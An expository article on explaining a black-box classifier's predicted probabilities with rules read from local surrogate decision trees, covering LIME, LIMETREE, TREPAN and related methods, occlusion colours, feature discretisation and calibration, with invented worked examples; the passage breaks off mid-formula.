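# Explaining a black-box classifier's confidence with rules read from the paths of a surrogate decision tree

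## Black-box probabilities, surrogate trees and rules

Rule extraction from a surrogate decision tree explains the output of a machine-learning classifier whose inner workings are secret or too complex to interpret. For each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, the classifier returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. To explain one of those probabilities, an analyst feeds the classifier many altered versions of the input, records the outputs and fits a small decision tree to them. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if the dog's face is visible and the ball is hidden, the probability of 'golden retriever' is 0.82". The path with the highest probability for a chosen class gives the conditions that, according to the tree, most favour that class.

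### Black boxes and surrogates

A probabilistic classifier returns a probability for every class, whereas a plain classifier returns only the predicted class. *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, for which an image classifier returns 99.28% for tennis ball, 0.67% for golden retriever and 0.04% for Labrador retriever. The probabilities add up to 100% over all the classes, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

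Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, which may be due to commercial secrecy or size. The method described here needs only a narrower definition, in which a black box is a classifier that an analyst can query for outputs and whose internals play no part in the explanation. A neural network with published weights is still a black box if the explanation uses only its inputs and outputs. Methods that explain classifiers this way are called model-agnostic because they work on any classifier that can be queried.

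A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) describe a developer who trains the black box on the true labels and an analyst who then trains the surrogate on the black box's predictions. The black box still makes the classifications, and the surrogate explains them. The surrogate has two scores that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often it matches the truth, and fidelity, the score that matters for an explanation, is how closely it matches the black box. In a test on whether US unemployment would fall, Renard and colleagues fitted one surrogate tree that agreed with its black box on 74% of cases and with the actual outcome on 75%. Both figures had wide margins, but a tree with these scores matches the black box no better than it matches the facts.

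A surrogate may cover the whole black box (a global surrogate) or only its behaviour around one input (a local one). Explaining the classifier's output for the dog photograph requires a local surrogate.

### From a path to a rule

Suppose the photograph has three interpretable features (properties a person can recognise): the ball, the dog's face and the dog's coat. Each is either visible or blacked out, which makes 2³ = 8 versions of the picture. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

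| Ball | Face | Coat | Probability of golden retriever | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.01 | tennis ball |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.03 | tennis ball |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.01 | tennis ball |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.03 | tennis ball |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.94 | golden retriever |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.70 | golden retriever |
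| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.52 | golden retriever |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.08 | some other class |

A decision tree sorts these versions by a series of tests. A tree with two splits might test the ball first. All four versions with a visible ball go straight to an end point, or leaf. The four without it go on to a test of the face, which sends two of them to one leaf and two to another. The tree never tests the coat. At each leaf it stores a leaf value, here the plain average of the black box's outputs for the versions that arrive there. Its three paths read as follows:

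- IF ball visible THEN golden retriever 0.02
- IF ball hidden AND face visible THEN golden retriever 0.82
- IF ball hidden AND face hidden THEN golden retriever 0.30

Guidotti and colleagues describe the same translation in general terms. The tests along a path become the conditions of an if-then rule, and the content of the leaf becomes its outcome. A single condition, such as "ball hidden", is a literal. Joining literals by AND gives a conjunction, which holds only if every literal in it holds. A path rule has the conjunction of all the literals from root to leaf as its condition and the leaf value as its conclusion. Since each version of the picture takes one branch at every split, it satisfies exactly one path rule. The intact photograph satisfies "ball visible", so it does not satisfy the rule with the highest probability for golden retriever, which requires a hidden ball and a visible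 face.

A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy it. The ball rule has a coverage of 50%, and each of the others has 25%. Precision is the share of the covered inputs to which the black box gives the class that the rule names. If a rule for "golden retriever" requires a hidden ball and a visible face, its precision is 100%, because the black box predicts that class for both versions it covers. If the rule instead requires both the ball and the face to be hidden, its precision is 50%.

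Neither measure means much until the analyst specifies which inputs it is calculated over. The 25% coverage here is calculated over eight altered copies of one photograph, so it can't be generalized to all dog photographs.

There is also a trade-off between the two measures, since adding a literal to a rule can only shrink the set of inputs it covers. The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, describes finding rules called anchors as an optimisation problem, where the goal is the greatest coverage among rules that reach a required precision. Its example, from a table of personal data, is "28 < Age < 50 AND Relationship = Husband AND Occupation = Blue-Collar", which has four literals because the age range has two ends.

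### Three meanings of confidence

Writers on this subject use "confidence" for three different quantities, sometimes within one paper.

In work on image classifiers, "confidence" usually means the predicted probability. *LIMETREE*, for example, gives a rule that specifies whether each of eight segments in a dog photograph is visible or hidden, "yielding 98% confidence" for Labrador retriever. The 98% is the black box's own output for that version of the picture. Path rules of the kind discussed here are meant to explain this probability.

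In work on rules, confidence more often means the share of inputs satisfying a rule's conditions that get the rule's class, which is also called precision. In *REASONX*, a tool for reasoning over decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) call the highest class probability at a leaf the confidence of the tree's prediction. For a surrogate tree, they say, this equals the fidelity at the leaf, which is the estimated probability that the black box outputs the same class. The share of cases with the class can differ widely from the black box's average predicted probability. In the invented example, the average is 0.82 at the leaf for a hidden ball and a visible face, while the share is 100%. If both outputs had been 0.55, the average would have fallen to 0.55 and the share would have stayed at 100%, provided golden retriever remained the top class.

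Statistical certainty about a rule's precision is separate from the black box's predicted probability. If an analyst draws random inputs that satisfy a rule and the black box gives the named class to all of them, the measured precision is 100% whether there were 10 inputs or 1,000. However, a standard one-sided calculation at the 95% level puts the true precision above 0.74 for the 10 inputs and above 0.997 for the 1,000. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm for fitting trees to neural networks, uses this kind of certainty to decide when a branch may end. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes how it queries the network for more examples until there is less than a 5% chance that the most common class makes up less than 95% of cases at a node. The 95% is a share of cases, and the 5% limits the uncertainty about that share. *Anchors* (Ribeiro,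 Singh and Guestrin, 2018) also describes an algorithm that finds high-precision rules "with high-probability guarantees", where the probability applies to the search and not to the class. If a tree has a leaf for every version of the picture, and the black box always returns the same output for the same version, there is no sampling and this uncertainty disappears, but the predicted probability does not change.

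### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For example, predictions with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). Of 1,000 predictions at 0.98, a calibrated classifier should get about 20 wrong. One that gets 150 wrong is overconfident, and one that gets only 2 wrong is underconfident. A path rule accounts for the 0.98 equally well in either case, so even a perfectly faithful rule gives no assurance that the prediction is correct. When Sokol and Flach black out only the segment with the ball in the dog photograph, the black box returns 97% for golden retriever. When they black out that segment and three others, it returns 98% for Labrador retriever. Both images show the same dog, so at least one of these near-certain predictions is wrong, yet the tree will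 yield a rule for each.

The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A score of 0 is perfect. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent network with 86.2% accuracy, and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer, with 81.8%. ConvNeXt was more accurate but worse calibrated. It tended to be underconfident, as did the other recent networks in the study, whereas earlier research had mostly found overconfidence.

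However, the same study found that confidence generally rises relative to accuracy when images depart from the ordinary. Older networks became extremely overconfident on corrupted pictures. An image surrogate learns almost entirely from unusual images, because the analyst blacks out parts of the photograph before each query. The study used other kinds of corruption, so the size of the effect could differ for blacked-out segments, but a good ECE on clean photographs is weak evidence that a probability of 0.98 is reliable for a picture with half its segments missing. Correcting the probabilities after training does not reliably fix this. A simple rescaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary images, but on the most heavily corrupted ones it left the ECE of another recent network, EVA, 0.034 worse than with no correction.

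Calibration varies just as much among classifiers for tabular data. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 tabular foundation models (networks trained in advance to handle new tables) with older methods on 160 classification data sets. Nearly all the foundation models ranked ahead of the older methods on both accuracy and ECE, but the model with the best average rank for accuracy did not have the best rank for ECE. Calibration was also often poor on data sets that were hard to classify. Differences can be large even on a single task. *ASD-Bench* (2026), a comparison of models for autism screening, reports an ECE of roughly 0.19 to 0.30 for AdaBoost, a well-established method that combines many weak classifiers, despite its competitive classification scores. The range for the foundation model TabPFN was about 0.003 to 0.071. An explanation of a probability of 0.9 from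 AdaBoost would look the same as an explanation of that probability from TabPFN.

### From TREPAN to LIMETREE

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to extract a readable decision tree from a trained neural network. The algorithm has the network label the training examples and then grows a tree from those labels. Ordinary tree learning has less data to work with at deeper levels, because each split divides the examples again. TREPAN therefore generates new examples that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and has the network label them too. In the published experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 examples. On four data sets, including votes in the US Congress and cases of heart disease, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that a conventional algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. On heart disease,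 TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8% and C4.5's was 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik noted that the procedure did not require the model to be a neural network. However, the trees were global and reproduced only the network's chosen class, without its probabilities.

Two decades later Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one prediction at a time, and its target is the predicted probability of a class. It also separates the features in the explanation from those inside the classifier: the explanation refers to words that are present or absent, or to patches of an image that are visible or greyed out, whatever the classifier does with them internally. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

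L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ gives more weight to samples close to the input x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees as one possible form for g, with depth as the measure of complexity. For their own experiments they chose linear models, which give each feature a fixed weight and add the weights up.

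A sum of that kind cannot express a condition that matters only in combination with another. In the invented example, revealing the face makes no difference on average to the probability of golden retriever while the ball is visible, but raises it by 0.52 when the ball is hidden. A linear model has to give the face the same weight in both cases, whereas a tree can test the face only on the branch where the ball is hidden. *LIMETREE* also notes that linear surrogates can output "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, and that LIME needs a separate surrogate for each class, so the explanations for two classes may be inconsistent.

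In *LIMEtree*, the preprint of the 2025 article, Sokol and Flach (2020) replaced the linear models with a single regression tree (a tree whose leaves hold numbers) fitted to the probabilities of several classes at once. The 2025 article credits one earlier group with a local surrogate tree that separates a single class from all the rest, and another with a shallow regression tree for explaining image classifiers. Sokol and Flach added a value in each leaf for every class being explained, so the rules for golden retriever and Labrador retriever come from the same splits. They kept LIME's interpretable features, so a literal in their rules refers to a segment of the picture rather than a pixel.

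## What the conditions in a rule refer to

The conditions in a path rule refer to interpretable features, which someone has to define before fitting the tree. An interpretable representation consists of a mapping that turns the input into a short list of these features and its inverse, which turns any combination of them back into an input the black box can score.

In *LIMETREE*, each of d features takes the value 1 or 0. The original input is always a row of ones, because the features are taken from its own contents. Every other combination describes an altered version, which the analyst builds with the inverse mapping. The tree receives only the ones and zeros. If the dog photograph has the features ball, face and coat, in that order, the intact picture is [1, 1, 1], and "ball hidden AND face visible" means x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1. The meaning of this rule depends on what the inverse mapping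 does to the ball when x₁ is 0.

### Words, segments and ranges

For text, the features are usually words, and x = 0 means the analyst has deleted the word. The sentence "the food was not good" has five features, and setting the fourth to 0 produces "the food was good". Text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so the black box scores a sentence that really lacks the word. The analyst can also use word stems or groups of words as features. If "not good" is a single feature, no rule can separate the effects of "not" and "good".

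For images, the features are segments, which are non-overlapping patches of neighbouring pixels. Image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so the analyst cannot delete a segment and instead covers it with a chosen colour. This is called occlusion, and x = 0 means that the segment is occluded. The literal "ball hidden" therefore describes the dog photograph with, for example, a black patch over the ball, not a photograph taken without a ball, in which grass or the dog's paws would fill the space.

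Columns in a table, such as income or age, are already readable, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as present or absent. One option is to set x = 1 only if a value equals that of the original row. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) gives the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. Foods with 0 g and with 100 g would both count as "absent", which does not match how people think about sugar content. The more common option is to cut the column into ranges, such as below 40, from 40 to 80, and 80 or above. Then x = 1 means that a value lies in the same range as the original, and x = 0 means any other range. For a column of categories, such as occupation, x = 0 means any other category. In both cases, x = 0 does not mean that the value is missing.

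### When a feature vector corresponds to one input

A representation is deterministic if each combination of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one input. For an image split into segments, [0, 1, 1] always produces the same picture if the analyst keeps the original pixels, the segment outlines and the covering colour fixed. For text, it always produces the same sentence if the analyst keeps the original order of the words. An image representation is not deterministic if the analyst picks a new random colour for every query, because the same vector then produces a different picture each time.

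When x records only whether a value falls in a given range, the original number cannot be recovered from it, because many incomes fall in one range and several ranges share the value 0. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) splits the inverse mapping for tables into two random draws. If x = 0, the first draw picks one of the ranges that do not contain the original value. The second picks a number within that range, for instance from a bell curve fitted to the training data there. If x = 1, the range is already known, but the second draw is still needed to pick a number.

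The effect on a rule can be large. Suppose a loan applicant earns 35,000 and the analyst has cut income into three ranges: below 20,000, from 20,000 to 50,000, and above 50,000. Suppose also that the black box gives a probability of approval of 0.1 in the lowest range, 0.4 in the middle one and 0.9 in the highest. The leaf for x = 1, where income is in the applicant's own range, correctly stores 0.4. The leaf for x = 0, where income is in either of the other ranges, mixes poorer applicants with richer ones. It stores 0.5 if the sampler picks the two outer ranges equally often, and 0.7 if it picks the highest range three times out of four. The black box gives no applicant either probability, and the difference between them comes entirely from the sampler. *LIMETREE*'s guarantee about the fidelity of its rules requires a deterministic representation, so it covers images and text but not tables.

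An analyst can avoid the random inverse by drawing complete rows of ordinary values, having the black box score them, and only then working out their ones and zeros. Sokol and Flach did this in their experiments on tables, with 10,000 rows around each original. This approach needs a sampling method that stays close to the original, because rows drawn from the whole table may have little in common with it. Photographs don't have this problem, since changing ones to zeros in a photograph automatically produces variations of it. The random step is still needed when someone has only a vector of ones and zeros and wants to recover a row from it.

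For tabular data, the tree can also split the original columns instead of ones and zeros. The conditions are then thresholds, such as "income above 50,000", and the tree can send poor and rich applicants to different leaves. This avoids merging ranges of values, but each leaf still averages the black box's probabilities over many rows, and those probabilities may differ.

### The number and shape of segments

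An algorithm usually produces the segments. SLIC, which Sokol and Flach use, clusters pixels by colour, while other methods detect edges. These methods don't recognise objects such as balls or faces, so a segment may contain half of one object or parts of two.

The invented dog photograph from the previous section shows what this does to a rule. With three segments, the highest probability of golden retriever was 0.94, for a hidden ball with the face and coat visible. Suppose instead that the algorithm had put the ball and the face in a single segment. Only four versions of the picture remain:

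| Ball and face | Coat | Probability of golden retriever |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.01 |
| visible | hidden | 0.03 |
| hidden | visible | 0.52 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.08 |

For a tree with a leaf for each version, the highest-probability rule is now "ball and face hidden AND coat visible", with a value of 0.52. The black box has not changed, and all four probabilities are correct, but following the rule now means hiding the dog's face. With the ball hidden and the coat visible, showing the face raises the probability from 0.52 to 0.94. No tree fitted to these queries can correct the rule, because they don't include the picture with the ball hidden and both the face and coat visible.

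Smaller segments make such accidents less likely, but each additional segment doubles the number of possible versions and can make the tree one level deeper. The photograph with eight segments in *LIMETREE* has 256 versions, while one with 40 segments would have about 1.1 trillion. Small segments also tend to be fragments without names, so the literals are harder to put into words. Sokol and Flach suggest merging segments that belong together even if they do not touch, such as all the pieces of a background. They also note that algorithms trained to find whole objects, or people drawing the outlines, seem to give better segments than edge detection, though the manual work is hard to scale up.

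### The colour of the cover

An analyst covers a segment to learn how the black box responds without the information in it. This works only if the black box does not associate the cover's colour with any of the classes, as it might associate blue with sky or water. In the preprint of *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach warn that a green cover would probably prevent the surrogate from identifying the tennis ball's segment as influential. If the probability of tennis ball stays high after a green patch replaces the ball, splitting on that segment would not help the tree predict that probability. The rules would then leave out the ball, even though it is the main object behind the prediction.

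LIME avoids choosing a colour by filling each segment with the average colour of its own pixels, but this may remove very little. A patch of plain sky or blurred background has almost the same colour throughout, so it looks the same after being filled. When the segments are small, nearly all of them are like this, and the picture becomes a mosaic that is still easy to recognise. Segmenting the picture with an edge-following algorithm makes this worse, because neighbouring segments get slightly different colours and the outlines of the objects remain visible.

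Sokol and Flach show how the colour used to cover parts of an image affects the result, using a photograph of a dog in the snow. Their black box gave it a probability of 84% for Eskimo dog. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and covered all but one. With average colours, the probability was still 78%. With a different random colour for each segment, which hides the contents but leaves the outlines, it was 56%. With black, it was 15%. A tree fitted to the average-colour pictures would give the ten covered segments little combined importance, while one fitted to the black pictures would give them a great deal.

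They then tested the effect on a larger scale, using photographs from the ImageNet validation set and Inception v3, a neural network trained on ImageNet. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. For each division, they covered every number of segments from none to all, making 100 random selections for each number. They repeated this for 11 ways of colouring the covered segments: six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), the average colour, and four schemes for choosing colours at random. They measured the squared difference between the probability of the original top class before covering and its probability afterwards. A small difference means that the black box could still recognise the picture.

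The average colour gave clearly smaller squared differences than the other ten colourings, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. The other ten gave almost identical results. Schemes that gave each segment its own random colour removed slightly less than schemes that used one colour for all segments, but the effect was negligible across the whole set, despite the 56% for the dog in the snow.

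This is good evidence against average colours, at least for Inception v3, but it does not show that any of the other colours is neutral, because the squared difference grows both when a cover removes information and when it introduces something misleading. Averages over many photographs can also hide problems with a particular one. White and black performed alike overall, but Sokol and Flach point out that white may hide little in a snowy scene. They recommend repeating the comparison for each new classifier and set of images, and choosing the cover case by case unless the images are very similar.

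Sokol and Flach question a well-known result because of the same weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to show that a classifier separating wolves from Eskimo dogs relied on snow in the background. Filling a patch of snow with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the predicted probability might barely change even if the classifier relies on snow. Sokol and Flach show that this fill is a poor way to test the conclusion, but they do not show that the conclusion was wrong.

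An analyst could replace a segment more realistically by putting another object in front of it or retouching the picture so that the background fills its place. "Ball hidden" would then be closer in meaning to "no ball". These methods are difficult to automate because they mostly require segments that contain one complete object.

### Where to cut a column

In tabular data, the positions of the cuts determine what a condition refers to, as the outlines of segments do in images. LIME cuts each column at its quartiles, the three values that divide the column's data into four equally large groups. Quartiles depend only on how common the values are. If the black box's output jumps at an income of 50,000 and the nearest quartile is 43,000, the range above 43,000 mixes inputs that the black box treats differently. The alternative is to place the cuts where the output changes, as a decision tree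 does.

Sokol and Flach compared the two methods on four data sets: wines, breast cancer diagnoses, Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes. Cutting every column divides the data into boxes, each with its own combination of ranges. Within each box they measured how much the target values differ, using Gini impurity for classes and mean squared error for numbers. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to boxes with more data points:

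Q = Σ |Hᵢ| L(Hᵢ) / Σ |Hᵢ|

where |Hᵢ| is the number of points in box i and L(Hᵢ) is its impurity or error. A low Q means that points in the same box have similar targets. The comparison covered the full data sets and also the neighbourhood of each point, defined as everything within 30% of the largest distance between any two points.

Trees reached the same uniformity as the quartile cuts with far fewer regions, which also means fewer rules to read. For house prices, the quartile cuts produced 441 occupied boxes over the full data set, and a tree did better with 80 leaves. Within local neighbourhoods, there were up to 337 boxes and 64 leaves. For diabetes, the tree needed 224 leaves compared with 428 boxes over the full data set, and 112 compared with up to 245 within local neighbourhoods.

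The tree had an advantage in this comparison because its training procedure minimises the same kind of quantity as Q, and because Sokol and Flach calculated the scores on its training data. They also used the true targets instead of a black box's outputs, which they argue makes no difference to the comparison. The tests show that trees fit the structure of given data efficiently, but not how well the cuts would fit new inputs.

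Finer cuts do not help much once the analyst converts the ranges to ones and zeros. That step merges every range except the one containing the original value, so only the two edges of that range still matter. Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three ranges per column may bring no benefit in this setting. They also advise against reusing one set of cuts for every row, which they compare to laying the segments of one photograph over another.

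### Groups of correlated variables

In a table with many columns, several may carry nearly the same information. A tree splits on one of them almost arbitrarily, and the rule then makes that column look more important than its near-duplicates. Renard and colleagues found this with 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. In a tree grown with TREPAN, the node on one side of the root started with growth in civilian employment, and the node on the other side started with growth in non-farm employment. The two series are so strongly correlated that either could replace the other, but a reader of the rules would take them for different conditions.

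The Concept Tree method sorts the columns into groups, called concepts, and restricts each split to columns from one group. Experts can define the groups. The documentation of the economic data, for example, lists eight, including housing, prices and the labour market. An algorithm can also form the groups, adding a column to a group if its absolute correlation with every member is at least 0.9. Each column belongs to exactly one group, and a column that resembles none of the others is a group by itself.

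A split in these trees can combine several tests. In a "3-of-3" split, cases that pass all three tests (A, B and C) go one way, and cases that fail at least one go the other. The first branch adds three literals to the rule, but the second adds the condition "not all of A, B and C", which is not a conjunction of literals. The group's name can make it easier to discuss the split as a condition about the labour market, but the exact rule still consists of tests on individual columns.

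Renard and colleagues measured fidelity to a random forest (a classifier that combines many trees) with and without groups:

| Tests per split | No groups (TREPAN) | Correlation groups | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 73% |

The standard deviations range from 2 to 9 percentage points, so most of these differences could be noise. Grouping may do some harm when each split has a single test, because Concept Tree can use each group only once on a path. For example, a path that has tested one labour market indicator cannot test another. Renard and colleagues suspect that this restriction is too severe. They report that the grouped trees were easier to understand, but their evidence is the judgement of economic experts, not a test with readers.

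### Features learned by a neural network

Another way to avoid coloured patches is to have a neural network learn the features. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) do this with ABELE, described in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. ABELE uses an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent features, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from them. It used four latent features for handwritten digits, eight for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.

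The decoder serves as the inverse mapping. ABELE generates many sets of latent features close to those of the original image and discards any that a third network, the discriminator, classifies as implausible. It decodes the rest into pictures, records the black box's class for each, and fits a decision tree to the latent features and classes. The black box therefore scores complete pictures of digits or shoes, without patches. The tree predicts a class rather than a probability, so explaining a confidence such as 0.98 would require a regression tree instead.

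The drawback is that the conditions no longer refer to anything a person can recognise. A condition such as "latent feature 3 is below 0.2" might involve the slant of a digit, its thickness or a mixture of several properties. ABELE therefore shows the user pictures that satisfy the rule and pictures that break it, instead of the rule itself.

The rebuilt images are also imperfect. On test images, the typical error per pixel was 43.64 for digits, 30.15 for clothing and 45.12 for colour photographs, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The error for colour photographs was more than twice the 20.26 measured on the training images. A rule about latent features therefore describes reconstructions, which may differ visibly from the image being explained. Guidotti and colleagues found that ABELE's trees matched random forests more closely than LIME's linear models did on all three data sets,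 while LIME's models were slightly closer for neural networks. They did not test the explanations on people.

Their evaluation also gives a second example of how the covering colour can affect results. They covered the pixels that each explanation method rated as less relevant and counted how often the black box still predicted the original class. With white or grey covers, ABELE was among the best methods on digits and clothing. With black covers, it was only average on clothing and did poorly on digits.

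### Concepts that a model has to detect

Properties such as "fuzzy body" are easy for people to understand, but they do not correspond to a fixed patch of pixels. One solution is to train a separate model, a concept predictor, to decide whether an image has the property. Then x = 0 means the predictor does not find the property in the unaltered image. This meaning is closer to everyday language than "covered in black", but the predictor can be wrong. If a rule depends on four concepts and each predictor is right for 95% of images, with independent errors, all four are right for about 81%.

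Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, show one way to take such errors into account. Their method, FLUENT, does not read rules from a tree. Experts write them, for example that a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax, has pollen on its hind legs, and has neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT then selects the rule that best fits the predictions for a given image. The weight of rule r for image x is

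w(r, x) = Pr(ℓ̂ | ℓ(r)) × Σ ∏ Pr(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) Pr(cᵢ)

The first factor is the probability that the classifier outputs the label ℓ̂ when the true class is the one the rule names. The sum runs over all combinations of true concept values that satisfy the rule, and the product runs over the concepts the rule mentions. For each concept, Pr(cᵢ) is how common the true value is, and Pr(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) is how often the predictor gives its present output for that true value. The error rates of the classifier and the predictor both come from labelled test images. A rule's share of the support is its weight divided by the total weight of all rules.

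A simplified example with invented numbers has two rules: bees with a fuzzy body are bumble bees, and bees without one are sweat bees. Half of all bees are fuzzy, and the predictor outputs "not fuzzy" for one bee. If the predictor is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a bee is fuzzy, the concept part of the formula is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 for the sweat bee rule and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the bumble bee rule, a split of 95% to 5%. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the values are 0.30 and 0.20, a split of 60% to 40%. The classifier's label can make up for a weak predictor. If the classifier labels this bee a sweat bee, and it gives that label to 90% of sweat bees and 10% of bumble bees, the weights 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.27 and 0.02, and the sweat bee rule has 93% of the support.

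Mirhaji and colleagues call this share the rule's confidence, but it is neither the black box's predicted probability nor the true probability that the rule applies. The formula treats the concepts as independent, although fuzzy bodies and hairy legs may well occur together. It also uses only the predictions for concepts that a rule mentions, so a rule with two concepts and a rule with four are weighted using different evidence. Each required concept multiplies the weight by a number below one, which can put a long rule at a disadvantage even when all its conditions hold.

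## Fitting a tree to the black box's probabilities

Once the features are defined, explaining a probability is an ordinary regression problem. Each row of a table represents one altered version of the input, with its features recorded as ones and zeros in the columns. The number to predict is the black box's probability for a class.

### The procedure

For a single class, the algorithm in the preprint of *LIMETREE* amounts to these steps:

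1. Draw feature vectors at random, or list all 2ᵈ combinations of the d features.
2. Map each vector back to an input, for example by blacking out the segments marked 0.
3. Query the black box with each input and record its probability for the class.
4. Measure the distance between each vector and the original, which is all ones, and convert it into a weight.
5. Fit a regression tree with one level of splits, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the weighted squared error.
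6. Store in each leaf the weighted average of the black box's probabilities for the versions that reach it.
7. Calculate the loss, which is the weighted average of the squared differences between the tree and the black box. Stop if it is no higher than a chosen limit ε. Otherwise allow one more level and fit the tree again.

The first version of *LIMETREE*, from May 2020, stated the stopping condition backwards, as a loss of at least ε. An analyst who followed it literally would usually stop after one split.

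Listing all the combinations is practical only when there are few features. Sampling them at random instead makes the tree depend on which combinations are drawn. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the *LIMETREE* preprint calls this an illusion of stability, because another seed could still produce a different tree. Building the altered images and querying the black box can take considerable time and memory, but fitting the tree is fast because each binary feature allows only one split, at ½.

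The weights make the tree concentrate on small changes to the original. For images, Sokol and Flach use the cosine distance, which for a version with k of its d segments visible is s = 1 − √(k/d). (The preprint's formula omits the subtraction from 1, which would give the original the smallest weight instead of the largest.) They then convert the distance into a weight:

ω = √exp(−(s/w)²)

where the width w controls how quickly the weight falls. With three segments and the default width of 0.25 given in the first version of *LIMETREE*, the original has a weight of 1, a version with one hidden segment 0.76, and a version with two hidden segments 0.24. No theory supplies the right width. For the 2025 article, Sokol and Flach chose it by experiment for each data set.

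### An invented example with three segments

Suppose a photograph has three segments, showing a dog's coat (x₁), its face (x₂) and a ball (x₃). The probabilities below are invented. The last column is for a second class, used later.

| Coat x₁ | Face x₂ | Ball x₃ | Labrador | Golden retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
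| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

We give all eight versions equal weight to keep the arithmetic simple. A tree without splits has to predict the same number for all of them, and the average minimises the squared error. For Labrador, the average is 0.2575, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.813.

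Splitting on the ball creates two groups of four, with averages of 0.465 and 0.05. The squared differences from these averages add up to 0.467 in the group without the ball and 0.002 in the group with it. The split therefore reduces the error by 0.344, more than either alternative:

| First split | Average when hidden | Average when visible | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (x₃) | 0.465 | 0.050 | 0.344 |
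| Face (x₂) | 0.090 | 0.425 | 0.224 |
| Coat (x₁) | 0.195 | 0.320 | 0.031 |

The algorithm then repeats the comparison within each group. Where the ball is hidden, splitting on the face reduces the error by 0.397 and splitting on the coat by only 0.053. Where the ball is visible, there is hardly any error left to remove, but the face again does better, with 0.0016 against 0.0004. The tree now has four leaves:

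- IF ball hidden AND face visible THEN Labrador 0.78
- IF ball hidden AND face hidden THEN Labrador 0.15
- IF ball visible AND face visible THEN Labrador 0.07
- IF ball visible AND face hidden THEN Labrador 0.03

The leaf value of 0.78 is the average of the black box's probabilities for two versions of the picture, 0.96 with only the ball hidden and 0.60 with both the ball and the coat hidden. The black box does not return 0.78 for any version. With the cosine weights described above, the splits stay the same but the leaf value rises to 0.87, because the first version counts about three times as much as the second. Two analysts who query the same black box with the same eight pictures can therefore report different probabilities for the same rule if they weight the pictures differently.

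### Loss and complexity

*LIMETREE* keeps LIME's objective, which adds a penalty Ω for complexity to the loss L, but applies it to trees:

O(G; f) = arg min L(f, g) + Ω(g), over all g in G

Here f is the black box, g is one tree in the set G of possible trees, and "arg min" means the tree for which the sum is smallest. The penalty takes one of two forms:

Ω(g; d) = depth(g) / d  or  Ω(g; d) = width(g) / 2ᵈ

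The depth is the number of splits on the longest path, the width is the number of leaves, and d is the number of features. Both penalties equal 1 for a complete tree, which has a leaf for every combination of features. The depth penalty limits the length of the longest rule, and the width penalty limits the number of rules. Sokol and Flach suggest the depth penalty for extracting rules, and the width penalty or a mixture of the two for lopsided trees, where one path is much longer than the others.

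The loss can cover several classes at once:

L(f, g; C) = [1 / Σ ω(x′)] × Σ ω(x′) × a × Σ (f꜀(IR⁻¹(x′)) − g꜀(x′))²

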